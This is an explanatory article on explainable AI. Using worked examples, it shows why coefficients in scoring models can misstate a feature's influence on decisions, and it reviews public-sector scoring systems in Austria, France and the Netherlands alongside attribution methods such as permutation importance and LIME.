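# Explainable AI and the criteria and feature weights behind automated decisions

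## Criteria, weights and influence in an automated decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to help people understand why an automated system produced a particular output. Much of its importance comes from systems that score people. Lenders score loan applicants, employers score job candidates, and US judges consult scores that predict re-arrest when deciding on bail and parole. Someone who gets a bad score usually wants to know which facts about them counted and how much. The second question is harder to answer than it looks, even when the whole system is a one-line formula.

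Demand for explanations of automated decisions developed alongside automated credit scoring in the United States in the 1970s. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* entitled every applicant whom a lender turned down to a statement of the specific reasons. These statements give a few principal reasons and omit the rest. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan observe in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that some much newer explanation methods do the same. Research on interpretable machine learning goes back at least to the early 1990s, according to Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). It took off around 2016, when machine-learning models were already in use in hospitals, courts and banks, and new European data-protection rules had started an argument about a "right to explanation".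 Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence.

### From features to a decision

An automated decision of this sort takes two steps. First, a model computes a score from the features of a case, which are single pieces of input data such as income or years of experience. Then only applicants whose score is at or above a threshold get the loan or the interview. In the simplest models, the score is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a fixed number called its coefficient. Developers may choose the coefficients by hand, but in machine learning an algorithm picks the ones that best fit the outcomes of past cases. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit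 models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Lipton notes that FICO cites interpretability as a reason for this choice in its own technical report.

A hypothetical hiring screen has three yes/no features: whether the applicant has the required experience, whether they passed a skills test, and whether their employment history has a gap. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0.

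score = 3 × experience + 4 × test passed − 2 × career gap

The employer invites anyone who scores 6 or more. Three yes/no features allow eight kinds of applicant.

| Experience | Test passed | Career gap | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | −2 | rejected |
| no | no | no | 0 | rejected |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | rejected |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | rejected |
| yes | no | no | 3 | rejected |
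| no | yes | no | 4 | rejected |
| yes | yes | yes | 5 | rejected |
| yes | yes | no | 7 | invited |

A career gap rules a candidate out, even though it has the smallest coefficient in the formula. With a gap, the highest possible score is 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, which is too low for an interview. A candidate who saw only the formula would probably conclude that the test matters most and that a good record can make up for a gap, which is a fair reading of the score but not of the decision.

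Experience and the test are also required, since the best possible score is 4 without experience and 3 without the test. The screen is therefore equivalent to the rule "experience, and the test, and no gap", in which all three features play the same part. If the employer replaced the coefficients 3, 4 and −2 with 1, 1 and −1 and set the threshold at 2, every applicant would get the same answer as before.

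If the threshold drops from 6 to 5 and the coefficients stay the same, applicants with experience and a passed test are accepted with or without a career gap, and everyone else is still rejected. The gap still subtracts two points from the score, but it no longer changes anyone's result. A criterion, in the sense that matters to an applicant, is a feature or a condition on features that can change the decision. The career gap is a criterion at a threshold of 6 but not at 5, and nobody could learn this from the coefficient, which is the same in both cases.

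A feature's influence is how much the score or the decision changes when the feature changes, in one case or across a population. The gap lowers any applicant's score by two. With the threshold back at 6, it determines the decision for an applicant who has the experience and passed the test, but has no effect on the decision for an applicant who lacks either.

### Black boxes and explanations of them

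Few applicants get to see a formula. A model whose workings are hidden is usually called a black box, and Rudin points out that the term covers both functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that a company keeps proprietary. These two kinds of black box need different remedies. If an employer kept the hiring screen confidential, it would be a black box even though anyone could do the arithmetic, and publishing the formula would solve the problem completely. Publishing the millions of parameters of a neural network would not help most readers understand it.

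Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, make the separation more carefully. They argue that secrecy has little to do with machine learning, because firms have always withheld the basis of their decisions to protect an investment or to stop people from gaming the system. Source code has also always been meaningless to people who cannot read code. Learned models differ partly because of what the paper calls inscrutability, where the rules are so numerous and entangled that even an expert with full access cannot follow them. The paper traces this to four mathematical properties. A model is easier to follow if its output changes at a steady rate with each input (linearity), always moves in the same direction (monotonicity) and has no sudden jumps (continuity), and if the model has few variables (low dimensionality). The score in the hiring screen does well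 on all four. The decision does worse because it depends on a threshold. Raising an applicant's score from −2 to 5 does not change the decision, but two more points do.

One broad way to deal with complexity is to build a model that people can read. Lipton gives a strict test for this, called simulatability, which requires that a person be able to work through every step from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. The other is to keep the complex model and use a separate method after training to explain its output, which is called a post-hoc explanation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes the contrast as one between how a model functions and how it behaved. A post-hoc explanation can be useful without describing the model's internal workings, much as people give reasons for their actions without knowing what their neurons did.

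The trouble is faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation matches what the model does. In the common case that Rudin has in mind, the explanation is itself a second, simpler model that imitates the first. It cannot match perfectly, she argues, since a perfect match would be the original model, and an explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. The hiring screen shows how little a high rate of agreement can be worth. Suppose a consultant explains it as "you need experience and a passed test". That rule gives the right answer for seven of the eight kinds of applicant. It fails only for the person with experience, a passed test and a career gap, who is the one person for whom the gap decided the matter. (The rule "we reject everybody" is also right for seven of the eight.)

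A model can reproduce another model's outputs while using different features. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had weight even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, and that ProPublica's finding therefore described its own model rather than COMPAS. Her objection seems right about how COMPAS computes its scores, but it leaves open whether the scores disadvantage one group more than another, a separate complaint that does not depend on which features COMPAS uses.

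Rudin's argument that explanations must be partly wrong is strongest against explanations that try to cover the whole model. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a population, while a local explanation deals with a single decision. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) draws the same distinction. "Without the career gap you would have had an interview" is a local explanation for the applicant who scored 5, and it is exactly true of the model. But it does not help the applicant who scored 4, who had no gap and lacked experience. It also does not show how many applicants missed interviews because of career gaps, since that depends on how many people with gaps had the experience and passed the test.

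### What it can mean to say that a system uses a feature

When someone says that a system "uses" career gaps, they may mean that the information is available to it, that the feature has a coefficient, that the feature influences outcomes, or that its use is justified. People infer each of these claims from the one before it without noticing, and any of these inferences can be wrong.

An automated system may collect information that its scoring formula does not use, such as a postcode on an application form. Decision-makers may also wrongly assume that the score includes an obviously relevant factor. According to Rudin, COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, but its prediction does not depend on the seriousness of the current crime. Judges know the charge and are supposed to combine it with the score themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

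The threshold of 5 showed that a coefficient does not imply influence. The best evidence that this is a problem in practice comes from outside machine learning, in research on composite indices. Such indices rank countries or universities by adding up weighted indicators, as the hiring screen does with its criteria. Their developers publish the weights, and readers take them as measures of importance. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, argue that the ratio of two weights is instead a rate of exchange, which sets how much of one indicator makes up for the loss of a unit of another. In the hiring screen, passing the test is worth twice the penalty for a gap. Whether the test does more than the gap to separate high scores from low ones also depends on the applicants.

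To measure that, they use a statistic of Karl Pearson's, the correlation ratio. For a score *y* and a feature *x*, it is the variance of the average score at each value of *x*, divided by the total variance of *y*:

S = V(E(y | x)) / V(y)

A feature's share is the portion of the spread in scores that would disappear, on average, if everyone had the same value of that feature. When the features are uncorrelated and the score is a weighted sum, each feature's share is proportional to its squared weight times its variance.

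The first reason that stated and effective importance differ is variance. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third each. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1, publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the ratings and the others for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for the others, but its formula gives 1/9, which makes the shares add up to one.) Units and scales matter for the same reason, because an indicator that varies widely has more influence than one that barely varies, even when their weights are equal.

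The same arithmetic applies to the hiring screen. If half of all applicants have each feature and the features are unrelated, the test accounts for 55% of the variance in scores, experience for 31% and the gap for 14%. Now suppose that the test is easy and 95% pass. With the same formula, experience rises to 56% and the gap to 25%, while the test drops to 19%, the smallest share despite its having the largest coefficient. The test also has less effect than the gap on invitations. About 24% of this second pool get one. That figure would rise only to 25% if everybody passed the test, but would double to 47.5% if nobody had a career gap.

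Correlation between indicators is harder to fix than unequal variance, which the dean can remove by rescaling her three indicators. Even after rescaling, if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, each has a correlation ratio of 0.657 with the final rating, against 0.227 for publications. Teaching and administration have more influence because they move together. A researcher on her staff could fairly complain that the equal weights value teaching about three times as much as research.

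The same is true of real indices. The 2009 Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to rank countries, had four indicators with quite different weights. Paruolo and colleagues computed the indicators' correlation ratios for 142 countries.

| Indicator | Stated weight | Correlation ratio with the index |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| GDP per capita | 0.33 | 0.84 |
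| Adult literacy | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Enrolment in education | 0.11 | 0.81 |

Enrolment has a third of the weight of life expectancy but influences the ranking of countries just as much. Rich countries tend to be healthy, literate and schooled, so any one of the indicators produces roughly the same ranking, and the weights are, in the paper's phrase, "little more than cosmetic". Components with equal weights can also differ greatly in influence. The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its components a weight of 2/7 each, but fixing one would remove 67% of the variance in the index and fixing the other only 9%, because some components were negatively correlated.

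Paruolo and colleagues tried to solve for the weights that would produce the importance developers wanted in five indices. In four of them, the solution required negative weights, which would mean marking a country down for doing well on something. But weights can roughly match importance. In the 2010 version of the Human Development Index, the three components had equal weights and similar correlation ratios, between 0.84 and 0.90.

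The correlation ratio can mislead when applied to decisions about people, because a feature's ratio also reflects other features that vary with it. If a country raised only its school enrolment from the bottom of the scale to the top, the 2009 index would rise by 0.11, a third of the gain from the same change in life expectancy, as the weights imply. A feature with a coefficient of zero could have a high correlation ratio if it varied closely with features that have large coefficients. The correlation ratio is therefore good evidence of what separates high scores from low ones in a given population, but it doesn't reliably show how one applicant's score would change if a single feature changed. Methods that divide a single score among its features, such as those based on Shapley values, also require a choice about whether a feature's share should include the effects of features correlated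 with it.

Coefficients are also an unreliable guide to a feature's influence when features are correlated. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu risk, the coefficient on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those features, the coefficient partly reflects what kind of people get vaccinated.

Finally, a feature's influence on a decision does not justify its use. Selbst and Barocas argue that even a clear description of a system's rules does not explain why the rules are what they are, and that people tend to fill this gap with intuition. If the listed features seem sensible, they stop worrying. This habit works less well with machine learning, which is valued for finding patterns that nobody would have guessed. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who foresaw marketers choosing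 which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. Even when such a rule is fully disclosed and easy to follow, nobody can tell from it whether it is reasonable.

Even a real, well-measured pattern can be a bad basis for a decision. Lipton describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withheld the treatment that kept asthmatics alive. Someone reading the coefficient would have known exactly how the model used asthma, but would also have needed to know about hospital practice to see that this was dangerous.

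The same is true of the career gap. The eight rows of the table show that a gap bars people from an interview, but not whether people with gaps do the job worse, or whether an employer should hold a gap against them even if they do. The U.S. Congress answered a question of this second kind in 1976. Its amendments let a lender ask for an applicant's age and use it in a sound statistical scoring system, but the lender could not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant. This ban on a negative coefficient applied no matter how well old age might predict default.

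## Models whose weights can be read directly

Many models, though not all, have coefficients that an inspector can check for negative values. European governments have used several of these models to rank unemployed people and benefit recipients.

### How the readable models work

The hiring screen is a points-based scorecard, the simplest kind of readable model. Lenders' scorecards usually split a numerical feature such as income into bands and give each band its own points.

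Logistic regression, the method behind FICO's credit models, starts with the same kind of weighted sum, here called *z*, and turns it into a probability *p*:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The *x*'s are the features, the *b*'s are their coefficients, and b₀ is a constant that every case starts from. The second line converts *z* to a probability between 0 and 1, so a *z* of 0 becomes 50%. The coefficients are easiest to interpret through the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds in this model equal e^z, so raising a feature by one unit multiplies them by e^b, called the odds ratio, whatever the other features are. A coefficient of 0.69 doubles the odds, a coefficient of −0.69 halves them, and a coefficient of 0 leaves them unchanged, with an odds ratio of 1.

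The change in probability depends on the starting probability. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but raises one of 90% only to 95%. Developers who want a scorecard can rescale and round the coefficients, for example so that 20 points represent a doubling of the odds.

A decision tree uses a series of yes/no questions instead of coefficients, with a different branch for each answer. As a tree, the hiring screen has three questions (experience, test, gap) and rejects an applicant at the first wrong answer. This shows the criteria much more clearly than the coefficients 3, 4 and −2 did. But the order of the questions is arbitrary, and an applicant who has both no experience and a career gap will be told only about whichever comes first.

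Generalized additive models replace each coefficient with a curve:

score = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Researchers at Microsoft developed the explainable boosting machine, which learns a curve for each feature. A reader can look up an applicant's age on one graph and income on another, then add the values. The algorithm builds these curves from many tiny decision trees, each of which uses one feature and corrects a little of the error that the earlier trees left. It cycles through the features repeatedly, then adds up all the trees for each feature to make its curve. The model can also include a few terms for pairs of features, where the effect of one depends on the other.

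### Austria's jobseeker model

The Austrian employment service, the AMS, planned to sort jobseekers into three groups by their chances of finding work. The research firm Synthesis Forschung built the model and described it publicly in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), which includes a logistic regression that predicts whether someone will work at least 90 days in the next seven months. Anyone with a chance above 66% of doing so went into the high group. People with less than a 25% chance of working 180 days in two years went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the group determined which support measures a person could get.

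The equation's reference person is a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, no more than compulsory schooling, a service occupation and a steady work record, who lives in a district with a good labour market. His chance is 52%. The odds ratios below, and most of the probabilities, follow from the published coefficients.

| Difference from the reference person | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Chance |
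|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 0.87 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 0.75 | 45% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 0.88 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 0.50 | 35% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 0.51 | 36% |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 | 1.32 | 59% |
| Registered as unemployed in three or four of the past four years | +1.98 | 7.24 | 89% |

On a scorecard where 20 points double the odds, being a woman would subtract 4 points and being 50 or over would subtract 20. The deduction for care duties applied only to women, so a father who looked after his children alone lost no points for it. Holl and colleagues state this restriction in a list of fields, and their total of 81,000 possible combinations of features is correct only if men cannot have care duties.

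The coefficient for sex is small next to the others, but it could decide which group a person was placed in. With one short earlier spell of unemployment, the reference man's chance rises to 68%, which puts him in the high group, while a woman with the same record gets 65% and misses it. In the AMS data for people with a complete work record, 39% of men's cases fell in the high group at the outset, compared with 21% of women's, a much wider gap than −0.14 would suggest. A coefficient moves more people across a threshold when more of them are close to it, and women may also have differed from men in other features that the model counts.

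The forecasts for the high group were right about 80% of the time for both sexes. This is some evidence that the model did not simply underrate women, but it does not settle whether the state should use such forecasts to ration help. If employers reject women unfairly, an accurate model will predict further unfair rejections.

The disclosure was also incomplete. Holl and colleagues printed only one of several equations, though the document does seem to contain all the criteria, as the AMS said. Assignment to the low group depended on a separate long-term model whose coefficients they did not print, so someone in that group could not have checked the result. Recent migrants and young people without a full record also had their own models.

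Austria's data protection authority stopped the system in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban, but a higher court overturned that judgment and sent the case back. The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025). It based its ruling on the advisers' role in interviewing jobseekers and their power to correct the computed value, not on the coefficients. The ruling was of little use to the AMS, which had already had to delete the data. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* describes the project as definitively dead.

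### France's family-benefit risk score

CNAF, the French family-benefits fund, computes a monthly risk score for households that receive its payments, and inspectors use a list sorted by score to choose whom to check. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2022) asked CNAF for every variable and its coefficient. CNAF handed over old versions but refused to release the code in use. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to abolish the system. CNAF published the source code and coefficients of a new model on 15 January 2026, while the case was pending. This was the first time the code had been online, according to CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026).

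The new model predicts whether a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the developers chose logistic regression because people can read it. They trained it on 12,000 files that inspectors had checked at random, so the data do not just repeat earlier suspicions. They left out nationality, sex, address and the results of past checks. The model has two versions, one for months before CNAF began pre-filling income declarations and one for months after, and the final score weights the two by the number of months. Some of their odds ratios are:

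| Feature | Before pre-filling | After pre-filling |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Income of at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| File managed by a guardian | 0.3 | 0.3 |

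Each number compares a household with a reference category, such as one that receives less than €200 a month or no in-work benefit.

Both sides in the court case rely on this table. CNAF gives a reason for nearly every entry. For example, it says that recipients of the in-work benefit make more mistakes because they must declare many kinds of income every quarter, and that having a guardian helps to prevent mistakes. In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the claimants cite many of the same odds ratios as proof of direct discrimination, because they raise the scores of people who are poor or have a certain kind of family. CNAF accepts that several features reflect a household's economic situation, but replies that this is unavoidable when the benefits most prone to error are means-tested. The dispute is now about whether CNAF may use the numbers, which neither side contests.

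The table also does not show who gets the highest scores. CNAF's statisticians compared the top 5% of scores with all recipients. La Quadrature du Net reports that they found single mothers and households with a member from outside the European Union overrepresented in the top group, although the new model uses neither sex nor nationality. CNAF has told the court that its own study is not reliable or significant on this point. The claimants answer that the study covered every recipient in 2024, and a study of every recipient has no sampling error.

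No fixed score triggers a check. Whether a feature leads to one depends on everyone else's scores and on how many files the inspectors get through. CNAF emphasises that the score prompted fewer than 1% of all checks in 2024, but most of the others were automatic data comparisons. The score prompted 46% of the checks that inspectors made in person. Inspectors can depart from the list, but they check almost every file in the top 1%, according to minutes of CNAF's ethics committee quoted by La Quadrature du Net.

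CNAF has also published the weights of the previous model, which did use nationality. Its *Modèle DMDE 2018* lists an odds ratio of 1.6 for a claimant from outside the EU and 1.7 for a single-parent family. In a note for readers, CNAF explains, slightly inaccurately, that an odds ratio of 1.6 makes an overpayment 1.6 times as probable. That is roughly right when the risk is low, but a household whose risk is already 40% would go to 52%, which is 1.3 times as high.

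The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. They said in the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) that they expected a hearing in spring 2026.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model could not be read directly even after it was disclosed. It had 315 inputs, among them age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' impressions of people, and the city stopped using it in 2021 after its audit office had criticised the system. WIRED and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data, and published their findings in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Anyone can follow one small tree, but across 500 of them the effect of being a woman depends on the person's other features, so there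 is no single weight to look up. To measure a feature's influence, the reporters had to run the model on invented people and change their features. They found that it gave higher scores to women, parents and people with poor Dutch.

Amsterdam built Smart Check, an explainable boosting machine that flagged welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 features and left out sex, age and nationality. The city gave reporters access to the project, and *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes what happened. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the training data, and the difference shrank. But when they tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often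 than people without Dutch nationality, and women more often than men. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, so the city dropped it.

The developers could inspect every curve in Smart Check, but they could not have predicted from the curves who would be wrongly flagged. That depends on who applies and on what turns out to be true of them, so the developers could only find out by testing. Being able to read the model did at least let the city explain what it was giving up.

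### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin wants governments and companies to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions where a readable model would do as well. Her argument starts from the faithfulness problem, which is that an explanation of a black box can misstate how the model reached its decision. In bail and loan decisions, a wrong explanation harms the defendant or applicant.

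Rudin adds that people need to check the model and not just its output. COMPAS relies on many manually entered inputs, and she argues that typing errors in them have affected decisions about people's freedom. A judge can spot a wrong number of previous offences in a short list of rules, but not in a proprietary score. The judge can also see which facts the rules ignore and consider them separately.

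Those two premises would not be enough if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin therefore also claims that, where the features are meaningful in themselves, as they are in most tables of data about people, readable models usually do as well as complex ones. Her main example is a short list of rules that predicts re-arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County in Florida. (It also shows at a glance that it treats young men differently from young women, to which a defendant can object.)

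She concludes that no one should deploy a black box for such a decision if an equally accurate readable model exists. She also suggests a milder rule that would require developers to report how well a readable model did on the same task.

An obvious objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate, which matters to the people being scored. If a benefits office inspects 1,000 households and a black box is right about 600 of them while a readable model is right about 550, the readable model sends inspectors to 50 more households unnecessarily. Rudin's main rule doesn't cover this case because it applies only when the two models perform equally well, so its reach depends on how often they do.

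Recent comparisons mostly support her for tables of data. Kruschel and colleagues, in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. In *TabArena* (2025), a larger comparison by Erickson and colleagues on 51 datasets, the explainable boosting machine did better than linear models but ranked below the best tree ensembles and neural networks. A ranking doesn't show how large the differences are, and some may be too small to matter to an applicant. Still, because readable models are usually but not always about as good, the milder rule looks better. It would show how much accuracy a readable model loses in each case before anyone had to decide whether to accept that loss.

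### When features overlap

Like the vaccination coefficient in Lipton's flu model, some of the French odds ratios depend on what else the model includes. In CNAF's sample, 29% of households that receive more than €525 a month in family allowances had a large overpayment, against 19% of those with no family allowances. Yet the version of the model for the months before pre-filling gives the households above €525 an odds ratio of 0.8, which makes large families look like a low risk.

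Both numbers can be right. The odds ratio compares households that are alike in every other feature of the model, but in practice they never are. The factor of 0.8 for family allowances can't apply by itself, because a household with €525 in allowances necessarily receives more than €200 in benefits, which multiplies its odds by 1.5. If it also gets the higher rate of a supplement for families with three or more children, that multiplies its odds by another 1.6. The combined factor is 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.6 = 1.92, so the odds nearly double.

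Nationality in the 2018 model shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The odds of an overpayment were about twice as high for claimants from outside the EU as for French claimants. The nationality coefficient accounts for a factor of 1.6, and the regression attributed the rest to features correlated with nationality.

When two features nearly duplicate each other, the data barely determine how to divide the weight between them. Suppose an employer has records on 1,000 past employees and wants to predict who does well. For 960 of them, years worked equals years since leaving school. The other 40 have career gaps. All 40 left school seven years ago, but 20 have worked for four years and 20 for two. Half of each group did well. The employer considers three models, each of which recommends anyone who scores at least 10.

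| Model | Weight on years worked | Weight on years since school | 4 years worked, 7 since school | 2 years worked, 7 since school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 8, rejected | 4, rejected |
| B | 0 | 2 | 14, accepted | 14, accepted |
| C | 1 | 1 | 11, accepted | 9, rejected |

The three models make the same decisions about the 960 people without a gap. Each is wrong about 20 of the 40 people with gaps. Model A rejects 20 people who did well, model B accepts 20 who did badly, and model C makes ten mistakes of each kind. If the models are also wrong about 130 of the people without a gap, all three are right about 850 of the 1,000 people.

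The tie would break if one person's outcome were different. B would be the most accurate model if one more of the people with two years' work had done well, and A would be if one more of those with four years' work had done badly. The weight on years worked would therefore be either 2 or zero, depending on one person's record in a thousand. This is what statisticians mean when they say that correlated features make coefficients unstable.

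Model multiplicity is the existence of several equally accurate models that use different weights or treat individuals differently. The statistician Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Correlated features make it more common, but it can occur without them. Small decision trees are especially prone to it, since a slight change in the data can put a different question at the top and rearrange everything below.

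Rudin counts multiplicity as a point in her favour, because if many models are about equally accurate, there is a good chance that at least one is simple enough to read. But multiplicity also weakens a defence that employers and agencies like to use, that the data forced their choice of weights. Even if an employer who picks model A publishes both weights and describes the model accurately, an applicant with a career gap could point out that model B is just as accurate and would have accepted her. Some legal scholars regard that as a reason to reverse the decision.

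## How feature attribution methods divide a score among its inputs

The reporters in Rotterdam tested the welfare-fraud model by changing facts about invented people. Feature attribution methods do this systematically. They compare a model's outputs across many altered inputs and give each feature a number for its share in the result. Most of them work on any model that an analyst can run, including one whose workings nobody can interpret. But a feature's share can be defined in several ways, and the numbers depend on which definition the analyst uses.

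The examples below use the hiring screen with a threshold of 6. They assume that half of all applicants have the experience, half passed the test, and 10% have a career gap, and that these features are independent of one another. The screen invites 22.5% of applicants. One applicant has the experience and passed the test but is rejected because her career gap lowers her score to 5.

### Permutation importance

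Permutation importance describes a whole model. An analyst measures the model's error on past cases, shuffles one feature so that each person gets somebody else's value, and measures the error again. If the error rises a lot, the model needed that feature to predict well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

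reliance = error with the feature shuffled / error with the original data

A ratio of 1 means that shuffling made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled the error.

Suppose the employer once hired a group of applicants without screening them and rated their work after a year. The score predicts these ratings correctly on average for every kind of applicant, with a mean squared error of 4. Fisher and colleagues prove a formula for linear models which implies that shuffling a feature in this case raises the error by twice the feature's squared coefficient times its variance. The error rises to 8.5 for experience, 12 for the test and 4.72 for the career gap, so the ratios to the original error are about 2.1, 3.0 and 1.2.

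Now suppose that career gaps have nothing to do with how well people work, but the employer subtracts the two points anyway. Shuffling the gaps would not change the model's error, so the ratio would be exactly 1. That would suggest the model doesn't rely on gaps, even though the screen would still reject everyone who has one. If people with gaps did better than others, the ratio would fall below 1. Permutation importance measures how much a feature helps a model predict, so it can miss a harmful criterion that has no bearing on how well people work.

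The ratio also describes only one model, and an equally accurate model may rely on other features, a problem known as model multiplicity. Fisher and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. For COMPAS, they studied a flexible class of models that could predict its scores fairly accurately, and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors. Unlike ProPublica's analysis, theirs does not assume that COMPAS is linear. It does assume that at least one model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which nobody can check without seeing the formula.

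### LIME

A rejected applicant will care more about her own case. In Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the proposed answer is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It starts from the idea that a complicated model may behave roughly like a weighted sum near any one case, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. The method has four steps:

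1. Make many altered copies of the case.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the outputs, so that mistakes on nearby copies count for more.

The coefficients of the fitted model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

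Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where *f* is the original model, *z* is an altered copy, *z′* is a simplified yes/no description of it, and π(*z*) is its weight. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which can set a limit on the number of features.

For tabular data, the standard software first divides each numerical feature into ranges, four by default (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). It then records whether each copy falls in the same range as the original. An applicant might therefore read that an income between two amounts counted against her, and a small raise that moved her into the next range could completely change the explanation. Each feature on which a copy differs from the original reduces that copy's weight by the same factor.

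The hiring screen is small enough to work through by hand, because the rejected applicant has only eight possible copies, which LIME might draw equally often. If LIME explains the score, it fits the formula perfectly and returns +3, +4 and −2, however it weights the copies. The yes/no decision, coded as 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection, is not a weighted sum, so LIME's explanation of it depends on how the copies are weighted.

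| Weight of a copy with one change | Experience | Test | Career gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (distance ignored) | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.22 | +0.22 | −0.44 |
| 0.1 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.83 |

All three rows are correct fits to the same decision. When distance is ignored, the three criteria come out equal, as they are in the rule "experience, and the test, and no gap". When distance counts heavily, the fit depends mostly on the applicant and the three copies that differ from her in one respect. Only the copy without a career gap gets an interview, so the gap gets nearly all the weight. The second answer is more useful to her, but an analyst who accepts the software's default width for the neighbourhood may see only one of the two answers.

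Garreau and von Luxburg show that a feature's coefficient can even fall to zero at certain widths. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), warns that poor settings can make LIME miss important features. The fitted sum can also be wrong for the case it explains. In the middle row, it predicts 0.15 for an applicant whose actual result is 0.

Even a rough explanation can expose a bad model that scores well on accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts not used in training. LIME showed that its prediction for one post relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

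### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. Others had already applied the rule to model predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017) used it as the basis for SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP treats the features as the group's members and the model's output as the earnings. It divides among the features the difference between the output for one case and the output for a baseline, which is a reference case or population.

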